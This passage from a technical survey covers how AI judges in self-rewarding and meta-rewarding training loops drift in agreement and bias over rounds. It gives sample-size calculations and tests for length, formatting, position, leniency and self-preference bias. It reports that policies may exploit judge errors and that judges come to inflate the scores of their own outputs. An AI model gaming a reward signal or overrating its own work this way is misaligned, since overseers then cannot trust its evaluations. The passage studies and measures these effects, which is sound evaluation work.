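| Exact match | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Spearman's $\rho$ | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |
| Answers scored 5 out of 5 that people also ranked first | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Mean answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |

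Pairwise accuracy rose by 3 points, although neither round added grading examples. The authors suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

The results are less encouraging for the share of top-scored answers that people also ranked first. This measure is closely relevant to training because the loop takes the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. An answer picked at random from the test set would rank first about 35% of the time (1 in 2.85), so $M_3$ beat chance by only 8 percentage points. $M_3$ also scored slightly below $M_2$.

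Ties probably explain why the other agreement figures look so low. With three answers per prompt and no ties, 78.7% pairwise accuracy would require an exact-match rate of at least 36%, because a ranking with any error gets at most two of its three pairs right, but the reported rate is 13.1%. Without ties, $\tau$ would be 0.57, more than twice the reported value. The paper does not state a rule for the judge's ties, so a change in how often the judge tied could account for part of the trend.

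Changing the judge's instructions affected agreement much more than either round of training did. With the supervised baseline as judge, one scoring prompt gave 65.1% pairwise accuracy and another gave 26.6%. Agreement scores can be meaningfully compared across rounds only if the scoring prompt stays the same.

In the paper's human evaluation, three authors compared each model's answers with the supervised baseline's on 50 instructions, voting on each pair without knowing which model had written which answer. The advantage over the baseline grew from $M_1$ to $M_3$, in line with GPT-4's verdicts. With only 50 instructions, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment included no human check of the grades the models gave their own answers, which were the grades used in training.

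Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary because they ran only three iterations in a single setting. They note that longer answers may have contributed to the higher win rates, and they leave open whether the policy had learned to exploit the judge's errors. They expect the improvement to saturate in realistic use.

### Reading the length series

Answers grew by 460 units, probably characters, in the first round of AI feedback and by 1,000 in the second. Rising increments are typical of compounding, but the number of new preference pairs also rose by 75%. Per 1,000 pairs, answers grew by 116 units in the first round and 144 in the second, a much smaller acceleration. Proportional growth per pair did not accelerate, since the logarithm of the length rose by 0.089 per 1,000 pairs in the first round and 0.072 in the second.

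The number of pairs is only a rough guide to the amount of training. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and used another AI model, Claude 2, to compare the checkpoints' answers and decide when to stop. At 16 pairs per step, one pass through the data takes about 248 steps in the first round and 434 in the second, but the paper does not give the number of steps that each final model received. If Claude 2 preferred long answers, that could also have influenced the choice of checkpoint.

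The judge's measured accuracy against the held-out human labels rose while the average answer more than doubled in length, so rising agreement did not rule out a large change in the policy. The data cannot show whether answers grew longer because bias compounded across rounds or because the policy was trained more. A run with equal numbers of pairs and steps in both rounds would separate these explanations.

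### How many labels a small change requires

Suppose a judge starts at 80% pairwise accuracy and a team wants to detect a drop of 3 points. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each round has its own sample of pairs, the number needed per round is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, and 7.85 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, from the two error rates. For 0.80 and 0.77, $n$ is about 2,900.

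Rejudging the same pairs requires a far smaller sample, because pairs whose verdict stays the same drop out of the comparison. If a share $\psi$ of the verdicts changes, the number of pairs needed is about $7.85\,\psi/(p_1-p_2)^2$. For example, if 6.5% of the verdicts go from right to wrong and 3.5% go from wrong to right, $\psi$ is 10% and about 870 pairs are needed.

| Drop from 80% | Separate samples, pairs per round | Same pairs, 10% of verdicts change |
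|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 | 310 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 870 |
| 2 points | 6,500 | 1,960 |
| 1 point | 25,600 | 7,850 |

Yuan and colleagues do not say whether their 541 evaluation examples are prompts or single answers. If they are prompts, the test set holds roughly 1,400 pairs or more; if they are answers, it holds about 500. Assuming 10% of verdicts changed between any two models, the total rise of 3 points is 3.6 standard errors in the larger case and 2.1 in the smaller. The individual steps of 1.7 and 1.3 points are harder to distinguish from noise, at about 2.0 and 1.6 standard errors in the larger case and 1.2 and 0.9 in the smaller. These figures are all somewhat too high because pairs that share a prompt are not independent. They also don't measure how much a second training run would differ, since the paper reports only one.

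Errors in the human labels further increase the number of pairs needed. If two raters agree 85% of the time, as in the study by Ahmad and colleagues, and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 8% of the time. A true drop of 3 points in agreement then appears as 2.5, and detecting it takes about 40% more pairs. Using the majority vote of several raters reduces this loss but requires more human judgments per pair.

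### Old labels and new answers

Giving the judge the same fixed set of pairs in every round has a serious limitation, because the policy's answers grow steadily less like the ones in the set. In the Self-Rewarding experiment, the test answers were written by humans, but by the second round of AI feedback the judge was grading a model whose answers were growing far longer.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between prediction quality on the training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers. If the policy produces answers in styles or lengths that were rare in the labelled data, the reward model has to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* notes that two judges can also differ in which pairs they leave tied, and so in which pairs remain after filtering to train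 the policy. A fixed test set does not measure either effect.

An experiment with several languages shows how much accuracy can change when the labelling rule stays the same. In *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-Improving*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B for two rounds without a judge. For a German prompt, for example, they had the model translate its English answer into German, and labelled the translation as better than the answer it had written directly in German. For English prompts, they labelled the original English answer as better than one translated from another language. They then asked GPT-4 to compare 100 such pairs per language and counted how often it agreed with the rule.

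Before training, this reward accuracy was 0.79 in Japanese, 0.74 in Russian, 0.72 in English and 0.70 in German, but only 0.60 in French and 0.57 in Spanish and Italian. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on pairs from the updated models, accuracy in Russian and German had fallen towards the level of the weaker languages. It dropped sharply in Japanese and rose in Italian, neither of which was in the training data. The original model had often answered Japanese prompts in the wrong language, so a translated English answer was easily better. The trained model made that mistake less often, so the translated answer was less reliably the better one.

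Labels collected before training would still have shown 0.79 accuracy for Japanese. The weakening signal also fits the policy's results. In Russian, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 7.8% to 18.0% in the first round but only to 19.3% in the second. In German, it rose from 8.7% to 16.9% and then fell to 16.0%. The accuracy figures are rough because GPT-4 stood in for human raters and 100 pairs give a standard error of about 5 points, so 0.57 is not clearly better than chance.

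The direct remedy is to have people label pairs of the current policy's answers in every round. Because the pairs are new each time, the requirement returns to about 2,900 per round. Four rounds with three votes per pair would take 34,800 judgments, or 1,160 hours at two minutes each. If the team still has the first judge, it can reduce this work by running both $J_1$ and the current judge on the same fresh pairs, which restores the paired comparison and its smaller label requirement. About 870 labels are then enough to test whether the updated judge is 3 points worse than the original on current answers, if the two differ on 10% of verdicts. The team cannot tell from this comparison whether current answers have become harder for both judges.

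Old labels can sometimes be reused with different weights. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes retraining a reward model on its original labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to write. The method improved results in summarisation and chatbot training. The same weights could in principle be used to estimate a judge's current accuracy from old labels. However, calculating them requires the probability that the original model gave each answer, which does not exist for human-written answers. Uneven weights also make the labelled set less informative. If 50 of 1,000 labelled pairs resemble current answers and each carries 100 times the weight of each of the others, the set is about as informative as 71 equally weighted pairs.

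In mathematics and other tasks with an answer key, labeling new answers takes almost no effort. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked all 25,600 answers that a policy wrote during a training run. The average reward from the paper's main judge stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and a comparison judge stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below it, so neither judge began to over-reward the policy on average as it changed. Open-ended answers have no answer key, and length and style can influence a judge most on these answers.

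### Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

Statistical methods can reduce the cost of fresh labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the basic difficulty. A small human-labelled sample gives noisy estimates, and a large AI-labelled sample gives biased ones. Prediction-powered inference uses the small sample to correct the large one:

$$\hat\theta=\bar H_n+\lambda\,(\bar J_N-\bar J_n)$$

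$\bar H_n$ is the average human label on $n$ pairs, $\bar J_n$ is the judge's average on the same pairs, and $\bar J_N$ is its average on $N$ further pairs without human labels. The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ from the data.

Suppose we want to estimate how often people prefer round-4 answers to round-1 answers. On 500 pairs, people prefer the round-4 answer 58% of the time and the judge prefers it 69% of the time. On 20,000 further pairs, the judge prefers it 70% of the time. With $\lambda=1$, the estimate is 58 + (70 − 69), or 59%. On the 500 pairs, the judge's figure is 11 points higher than the raters'. If that gap was 4 points in round 2 and 7 in round 3, the judge is overstating the policy's progress by more each round.

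The saving in human labels depends on how well the judge agrees with people, and it is often modest. When each side wins about half the time, a judge with 80% agreement can at best make 500 human labels as informative as 780. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in only 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. At that level, 500 labels are as informative as about 580. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would then make the estimate's variance about 27% higher than if the AI labels were ignored, which is the reason to tune $\lambda$. The paper's approach is to train a classifier that predicts where GPT-5.2 will agree with people, and to use GPT-5.2's labels only there.

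*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human labels are needed to reach a target precision when AI ratings supplement them. It also recommends keeping expert ratings as the standard for normative questions such as safety. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) takes a related approach, correcting the judge's individual verdicts using a small number of human annotations. The corrected verdicts were more accurate than the raw ones across the datasets tested, as were those from a simple logistic regression.

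These methods still need new human labels in each round, because a correction fitted to round-1 answers may be wrong for round 4. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most of them also assume that the choice of pairs to label does not depend on earlier preferences. A team breaks this assumption if it sends raters only the pairs on which the judge has begun to look unreliable, so it would need one of the newer methods designed for adaptive sampling.

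### Biases that people share with the judge

All the methods so far treat human preference as the truth. If people favour longer answers, a judge can agree with them more as it becomes more biased towards length.

Suppose 20% of the pairs in a test set contain two equally good answers, and raters who must choose pick the longer one 65% of the time. A judge with no length preference agrees with them on 50% of these pairs, while a judge that always picks the longer answer agrees on 65%. This increase in bias raises accuracy on the whole test set by 3 points, as much as the entire rise in the Self-Rewarding experiment. That experiment gives no evidence that this happened, but its accuracy figures cannot exclude it. In the public human data described earlier, the chosen answers were longer on average than the rejected ones. Some of that gap may reflect quality, because fuller answers are often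 better.

Splitting the accuracy score helps distinguish growing length bias from general improvement. The team reports accuracy separately for pairs in which people chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter. A judge that is becoming more biased towards length will tend to improve on the first group and get worse on the second, while a judge that is simply improving should gain on both. This split requires a larger sample. If people choose the shorter answer in 40% of pairs, finding 870 such pairs means labelling about 2,200.

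RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, has a hard subset that sets style against substance. The judge in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* scored 90.8 on the full benchmark, and a larger reference judge of a widely used type scored 87.3, a gap of 3.5 points. On the hard subset, they scored 86.4 and 77.4, a gap of 9 points. An overall accuracy score can therefore hide most of a difference in how judges handle style.

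The other option is to improve the human labels by having raters check facts before choosing or follow written rules about padding. This takes longer per pair and may lower agreement with ordinary users, some of whom want the longer answer. Statistical correction with AI labels does not help, because it reproduces any bias in the human labels.

### Small label sets wear out

Held-out labels are no longer independent once a team uses them to make decisions. Choosing a scoring prompt, checkpoint or stopping point by its agreement score fits the judge to those particular labels, even though none of them enter the training data.

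Suppose a team tests ten candidate judges on 200 pairs each and keeps the one with the highest score. If all ten are 80% accurate, each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, and if the judges' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 84% on average. On fresh labels in the next round, that judge's score will fall back to about 80%, and the team may wrongly conclude that the judge has become less accurate.

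*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports a case in which an optimiser rewrote the prompt of a judge that rated code repositories, to bring the judge's scores closer to reference scores. With the rewritten prompt, the judge gave the same score as the reference 80% of the time on a tuning set of 15 directories, but 51.9% of the time on the full benchmark of 54.

Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. If the tuning set was those 15, the judge matched 12 of them (80%) but only 16 of the other 39 (41%). Overfitting probably explains part of that drop, but some of it may come from the change of labeller.

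The paper also reports the benchmark score after each of six rounds of changes to the judge's prompt:

| Round | Change to the prompt | Exact match | Directories matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 |
| 2 | Stricter score definitions | 44.4% | 24 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 |
| 5 | Score caps for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 |
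| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 |

The author concludes that rewriting the rubric achieved nothing and that changing the order of the output, so that the judge gives its reasons first, worked. The new order is a plausible improvement, and the average error also fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points between rounds 5 and 6. But the exact-match scores are weak evidence for it, because round 6 matched the human labels on only three more directories than the original prompt did, and each was run only once.

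The usual remedy is to divide the labels into a tuning set and a sealed set that informs no decisions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system that used this split when tuning its agents' instructions. It kept the sealed cases from the optimiser and recorded only their overall pass rate. In the largest suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 tuning cases and by 10.5 points on 19 sealed ones. The author takes the similar gains as evidence of a general improvement, but 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases. The smaller suites had four to eight sealed cases each, so one case moved the score by 12 to 25 points.

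A sealed set large enough to detect a 3-point drop needs the 870 or 2,900 pairs calculated above, in addition to the tuning set. It also has to stay sealed. Yuan and colleagues compared their two scoring prompts on the same kind of held-out data that they later used to measure the judge's progress. This probably contributed little to the rise in accuracy, because the gap between the prompts was far too large for selection to explain and the chosen prompt stayed the same across rounds. If the candidate prompts had scored closer together, or if a new prompt had been chosen in every round, the same practice could have created a trend by itself.

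## Tests for each named bias, repeated every round

An agreement score counts the judge's mistakes but does not show whether they favor or penalize a particular feature. Each test for a named bias measures this for one feature. A team builds a set of test pairs once, runs the judge on them after every round and compares the scores.

| Bias | What the judge sees | Score | How answer quality can distort it |
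|---|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer and a padded version of it | Share of wins for the longer answer minus share for the shorter | The padding may contain something useful |
| Formatting | The same text with and without bold type, headings and lists | Share of wins for the formatted version minus share for the plain one | Formatting can make a text easier to read |
| Position | Each pair twice, with the order swapped | Share of wins for the first answer minus share for the second | A large gap in quality hides the bias |
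| Leniency | Answers that people have also accepted or rejected | Judge's acceptance rate minus the human rate | A judge should accept more answers if the answers improve |
| Self-preference | Its own answers and another model's | Share of wins the judge gives its own answers minus the share a gold judge gives them | The better writer deserves to win more often |

All five scores measure the judge. Length and formatting can also be measured in the policy, without a judge, by averaging the number of words, bold phrases or list items in its answers to a fixed set of prompts. The other three biases cannot be measured in the policy, because it does not control the position of its answer, and leniency and self-preference occur only in grading.

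The first three scores range from −1 to 1, and ties count for neither side. Each score is twice the $b^J_t$ defined earlier if $b^J_t$ gives half credit for ties.

Length, formatting and position tests need no human labels, so a team can make new pairs from the current policy's answers every round while also keeping the fixed set. If the score on the fixed pairs changes by more than sampling noise, the judge has changed. If only the score on the new pairs changes, the policy's answers are the likely cause.

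### Length and formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran these tests on five judge models released in 2024 and 2025. For the 50 pairs that tested for length bias, an AI model expanded answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
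| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The length scores are rough. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be due to chance unless nearly all its other verdicts were ties.

A judge might prefer the padded answers because it treats extra detail as a sign of quality. As a check, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer version was better. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88 to 100% of these pairs. They can therefore distinguish complete answers from shortened ones, but three of them also reward padding.

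A judge's preference for formatting can be checked against people's. Two annotators preferred the formatted version in 57% of 30 of the pairs, on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges preferred it 73 to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time. Only the amount by which a judge's preference exceeds the human rate counts as bias, and the human rate is uncertain because it comes from only two annotators.

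Scoring mistakes can reverse the result. The longer answer was in the first slot in 34 of the 50 length pairs, and Soumik's original analysis mixed up slot and length. A list in the paper still includes the claim that all five judges prefer concise answers, although three prefer long ones according to the corrected scores.

A harder test sets the feature against quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs that people had labelled. For stylistic biases such as length, an AI model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Their bias sensitivity rate (BSR) is

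$$\text{BSR}=\frac{\text{correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit}}{\text{correct verdicts before the edit}}$$

For length, the rate was 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30.5% for o4-mini and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score counts only verdicts that were right at first, which excludes plain errors of knowledge. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in BSR. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B were 83.1% and 83.0% accurate on the unedited pairs, but their overall BSRs were 23.3% and 11.4%.

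A judge that reverses one verdict in ten at random would have a BSR of 10% without any bias, so Zhou and colleagues also counted the verdicts that went from wrong to right. Across 4,504 pairs covering 12 biases, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 verdicts from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of 22 percentage points of accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 and 291, a net loss of 2 points, so much of its overall BSR of 10.2% may reflect instability rather than bias.

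BSR is hard to compare across rounds because its denominator includes only the pairs the judge got right. A judge that improves gets more of the difficult pairs right, and a small bias is enough to reverse its verdicts on those. Its BSR can then rise even though its bias has not changed. Measuring the net change over the whole fixed set avoids this problem.

Making the edited pairs also involves a judge. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recheck the pairs and kept only those where its verdict still matched the human label, which left 291 of 500 length pairs. If Gemini shares the bias being tested, this filter removes the pairs most likely to mislead other judges and makes the test too easy.

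A reward model can pass a test for length bias and still train a policy to write longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) split a benchmark by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. The reward model FsfairX was right 95.1% of the time when the better answer was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. For GRM, the figures were 89.9% and 89.3%, which suggests almost no length bias. The researchers then used each model to label answers for a single DPO run on Llama 3 8B. The policy's answers grew by 20% with FsfairX and by 11% with GRM. Answers may have grown with GRM because the better answers among the samples it labelled were longer, or because those samples brought out a bias that the benchmark missed.

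### Position

Suppose the judge sees every pair in both orders and must pick a winner. Let $f$ be the share of pairs in which it picks the first answer both times and $s$ the share in which it picks the second both times. In all other pairs it sticks to the same answer. Then

$$\text{position bias}=f-s,\qquad \text{reversal rate}=f+s$$

With $f=20\%$ and $s=5\%$, the bias is 15 points and the judge reverses its choice on 25% of pairs. If both are 12.5%, the reversal rate is the same but the bias is zero, and the judge is only inconsistent. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only the reversal rate.

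Measured position bias depends strongly on the choice of answer pairs. Soumik showed the judges two identical answers and found a bias of at most 0.04, but a judge can easily call identical answers a tie. On real pairs from the MT-Bench benchmark, Soumik counted a tie whenever a judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, 32.8% of results were ties, though some of these may have been ties in both orders. A prompt that asked for reasoning and separate scores before the verdict cut the tie rate to 12.5%.

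Zhou and colleagues used pairs of answers in which one was better, and moved the better answer from first place to second. This turned 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's correct verdicts into wrong ones, compared with 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Position affects a judge's choice most when two answers are close in quality. If training makes the policy's answers to a prompt more alike, order will decide more of the pairs even if the judge is frozen. The position-bias score would then rise on new pairs but stay the same on fixed pairs.

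A judge can also look reliable because of its position bias. If it always picks the answer labelled A, it will repeat every verdict when a team reruns the test with the answers in the same order, but contradict itself on every pair when the order is swapped. Soumik cites JudgeSense, a 2026 benchmark of judges' consistency, in which eight of nine judges showed this "always-A" behaviour on pairwise tasks. Repeat runs are therefore informative only if they include both orders.

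### Leniency and self-preference

For a judge that accepts or rejects single answers, leniency is its acceptance rate minus the human rate on the same answers. This is the same as

$$\text{leniency}=\frac{\text{false accepts}-\text{false rejects}}{\text{all answers}}$$

In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues described earlier, the judge given mostly accepted examples had a leniency of 29.5 points. The judge given balanced examples had a leniency of −1 point but agreed with people the least. Zero leniency means only that the two kinds of error are equally common.

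The acceptance rate alone is a poor substitute for these tests, because a rise from 60% to 75% over four rounds could mean that the judge has become more generous or that the policy has improved. Distinguishing the two requires human verdicts on the current answers.

Self-preference has a similar difficulty. A judge that picks its own answers 90% of the time may be biased, or it may write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, deal with this by subtracting the win rate that a gold judge gives to the same answers. They call the result the DBG score:

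$$\text{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the true gap in quality between the judge's own answer and the other model's, $b$ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A positive score indicates self-preference.

Subtracting the gold judge's win rate from the one a model gives itself can change which model looks biased. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged each other's answers along with their own, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave itself 50.0%. The gold judge gave Qwen 54.5% and Llama 45.5%. The DBG scores are −2.2 points for Qwen and +4.5 for Llama, so only Llama favoured itself, although Qwen gave itself more wins.

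DBG still depends on the quality gap between the two models, because the logistic curve is flat near 0% and 100%, where the same extra credit moves the win rate less. With $b=0.5$, the score is 12 points if the two models are equally good ($\delta=0$) but only 4 points if the judge's own answers are much better ($\delta=2$). A policy that improves against a fixed opponent will therefore show falling self-preference even when $b$ is constant.

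Comparing log-odds largely removes this effect. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5-32B gave itself 62.8% of the wins, and the gold judge gave it 60.2%. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, gave itself 93.0%, and the gold judge gave it 92.4%. Their DBG scores of 2.6 and 0.6 points differ about fourfold, but their log-odds gaps are similar, at 0.11 and 0.09. Both differences from the gold judge are small, equal to 13 and 3 prompts out of 500.

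The gold judge in these experiments was a vote of three other language models. It matched human annotators on 74% of comparisons, and its win rates for whole models were within 3 points of theirs. This agreement is adequate for the largest scores in the study, such as 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen model, but several other scores are below 3 points. The gold judge also has to stay frozen across training rounds, or a change in its preferences will look like a change in the policy's.

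Much of self-preference seems to be a preference for a familiar style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in one style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This helps explain how self-preference could affect a loop in which the policy grades only its own answers. Both answers have the same author, but the judge may still favour the one closer to its usual style.

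The opponent model also needs to come from outside the training loop. After Chen and colleagues trained two base models on the same conversations, one model's self-preference (DBG) score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and the other's fell from 2.1 to 1.1. Training the opponent on the policy's own data could hide self-preference in the same way.

### Meta-Rewarding: a judge that trains on its own judgments

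*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few experiments that report named biases for more than one round. It extends the self-rewarding method, in which a model writes answers and grades them, by giving the model a third role. As "meta-judge", the model compares two of its own gradings of an answer and decides which is more accurate. DPO then trains the model on both pairs of answers and pairs of gradings.

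The starting model was Llama 3 8B, after some training on human-ranked answers. In each of four rounds, the model received 5,000 prompts, wrote seven answers to each and graded every answer 11 times. For each prompt, the meta-judge compared the gradings of the answer whose grades varied most, two at a time and in both orders. Each round continued from the last round's weights. The first two rounds trained on both answers and gradings, and the last two trained on answers alone.

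The meta-judge's biases changed sharply:

| Meta-judge | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the grading with the higher score | 63.0% | 97.7% |
| Positional bias, both gradings with the same score | 47.8% | 87.8% |
| Positional bias, gradings with different scores | 41.1% | 56.2% |
| Positional bias, average | 43.9% | 68.1% |

The paper's wording suggests that the first column describes the model before any DPO and the second describes it after one round. If the grading with the higher score nearly always wins, DPO teaches the judge to give higher scores. After two rounds, the mean score the judge gave had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Without human scores for the same answers, this rise cannot strictly be called leniency, but Wu and colleagues list the drift towards high scores as a limitation.

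They had tried to cancel the positional bias by weighting wins. If the grading shown first won 70% of the time, a win from the first position counted 0.3 and a win from the second counted 0.7. The bias persisted anyway, and they report that it hindered further improvement in the third round.

The paper gives no formula for positional bias, which makes its figures hard to interpret. When both orders are tested, a meta-judge that picks the higher score 97.7% of the time can reverse its verdict on at most 5% of the pairs with different scores, and it can pick the first position at most 52% of the time. Both limits are below the reported 56.2%, so the two biases were probably calculated on different sets of comparisons. The increase is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size is uncertain, and a single step cannot show whether the bias accumulates or compounds.

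Agreement scores were much less worrying. Wu and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with GPT-4 and with human rankings, counting ties as half correct. They ran the same tests on a comparison arm that used self-rewarding without the meta-judge.

| Agreement | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding, GPT-4, pairs chosen by the judge | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
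| Meta-Rewarding, GPT-4, fixed pairs | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Meta-Rewarding, human rankings | 63.2% | 57.7% | 66.6% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| Self-rewarding, GPT-4, pairs chosen by the judge | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Self-rewarding, GPT-4, fixed pairs | 51.5% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| Self-rewarding, human rankings | 63.2% | 63.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 61.5% |

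In the main test, each judge picked the answers it scored highest and lowest from a set of seven, and GPT-4 then compared the two. The Meta-Rewarding judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 60.1% to 64.5% between rounds 1 and 4, but a judge can raise its agreement on this test by picking pairs that are further apart. On the 170 fixed pairs, agreement went from 56.5% to 57.4% over the same rounds, well within the standard error of nearly 4 points. Agreement with people was the same at the end as at the start.

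A judge's bias can grow while its agreement with human rankings improves. Over the first two rounds, the judge's mean score rose by more than half a point, and its agreement rose from 63.2% to 66.6%. Raising all scores equally doesn't change the rankings, so it doesn't affect agreement.

In the comparison arm, the apparent effect of self-rewarding on the judge depends on when training stops. On pairs chosen by the judge, its agreement with GPT-4 fell by nearly 7 points in two rounds, then recovered to finish 3 points above the start. Results from two rounds would have suggested that self-rewarding damages the judge, while results from four suggest that it helps. The arm finished at 64.4% agreement without any training on gradings, against 64.5% for Meta-Rewarding, so the final figure is no evidence that the meta-judge improved the judge. The policies did differ, however. Their length-adjusted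 win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 25.5% to 39.4% for Meta-Rewarding and to 35.5% for the comparison arm.

### What length control does to the length series

Wu and colleagues did not measure the judge's length bias. They limited its effect on the policy by changing how the code selects pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The chosen answer is the shortest one with a score of at least

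$$S_{\max}-\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$$

and the rejected answer is the longest one with a score of at most $S_{\min}+\rho\,(S_{\max}-S_{\min})$. Setting $\rho$ to 0 restores the usual rule of highest against lowest.

In the earlier example of the sticking door, the scores were 4.7 for the padded answer C, 4.0 for B, 3.7 for A and 2.3 for D. With $\rho=0.32$, any answer scoring at least 3.93 can be the chosen one, and the code picks B (140 words) instead of C (310 words). D is still the rejected answer, so the length gap between the two answers in the pair shrinks from 220 words to 50.

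The control had a clear effect in round 4, when Wu and colleagues trained the same model with several settings:

| $\rho$ in round 4 | Mean answer length, in characters |
|---|---|
| Model before round 4 | 2,064 |
| 0 | 2,212 |
| 0.3 | 2,127 |
| 0.35 | 2,067 |
| 0.4 | 2,003 |

Average length stayed between 1,943 and 2,064 characters over the whole run, but the researchers changed the length control as they went. They used $\rho=0$ and a cap on the length of chosen answers in round 1, $\rho=0.32$ in rounds 2 and 3, and $\rho=0.4$ in round 4. The judge's length bias could therefore have grown while the policy's answers stayed about the same length, and only a separate test of the judge could rule that out.

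The need for length control also varied. In the comparison arm, $\rho$ was 0 for the first three rounds, with a cap on length in at least the first. Answers averaged 1,983, 1,940 and 1,967 characters, so they did not grow as they had in the original Self-Rewarding experiment. The two experiments differ in starting model, data and choice of checkpoints, any of which could explain this. A paper that uses length control should report the setting in every round and include at least one uncontrolled run.

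### Self-refinement without training

An older experiment followed a model's opinion of its own work over ten steps. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had six language models of the time write an answer, criticise it, revise it and repeat. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a better score. They defined self-bias as the average difference between the model's score for its own answer and the true quality:

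$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$ and $\theta_i$ is its true quality. Most of the translation tests used an automatic comparison with a reference translation as a proxy for true quality. For Yoruba-to-English translation, one human annotator also scored 50 examples per model before and after refinement, on a scale from −25 to 0.

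| Model | Self-bias, first draft | Self-bias, after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved according to the annotator's scores. For one sentence about diabetic mice, GPT-4's score for its own translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0 in two revisions, while the human score was −11 both times.

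The average can miss an important kind of error. Suppose a judge underrates nine answers by 1 point each and overrates the tenth by 9. The average bias is 0, but a loop that picks the highest score is likely to pick the overrated answer. Xu and colleagues therefore added a second statistic, distance skewness:

$$\text{dSkew}=1-\frac{D}{S}$$

The calculation pairs each error with every error, including itself. $D$ is the average distance between the two errors in a pair, and $S$ is the average absolute value of their sum. The statistic is 0 if errors are symmetric around zero and 1 if they are all equal and on one side. The ten answers in the example give 0.44. GPT-4's human-scored value rose from 0.45 to 0.69 over the ten steps.

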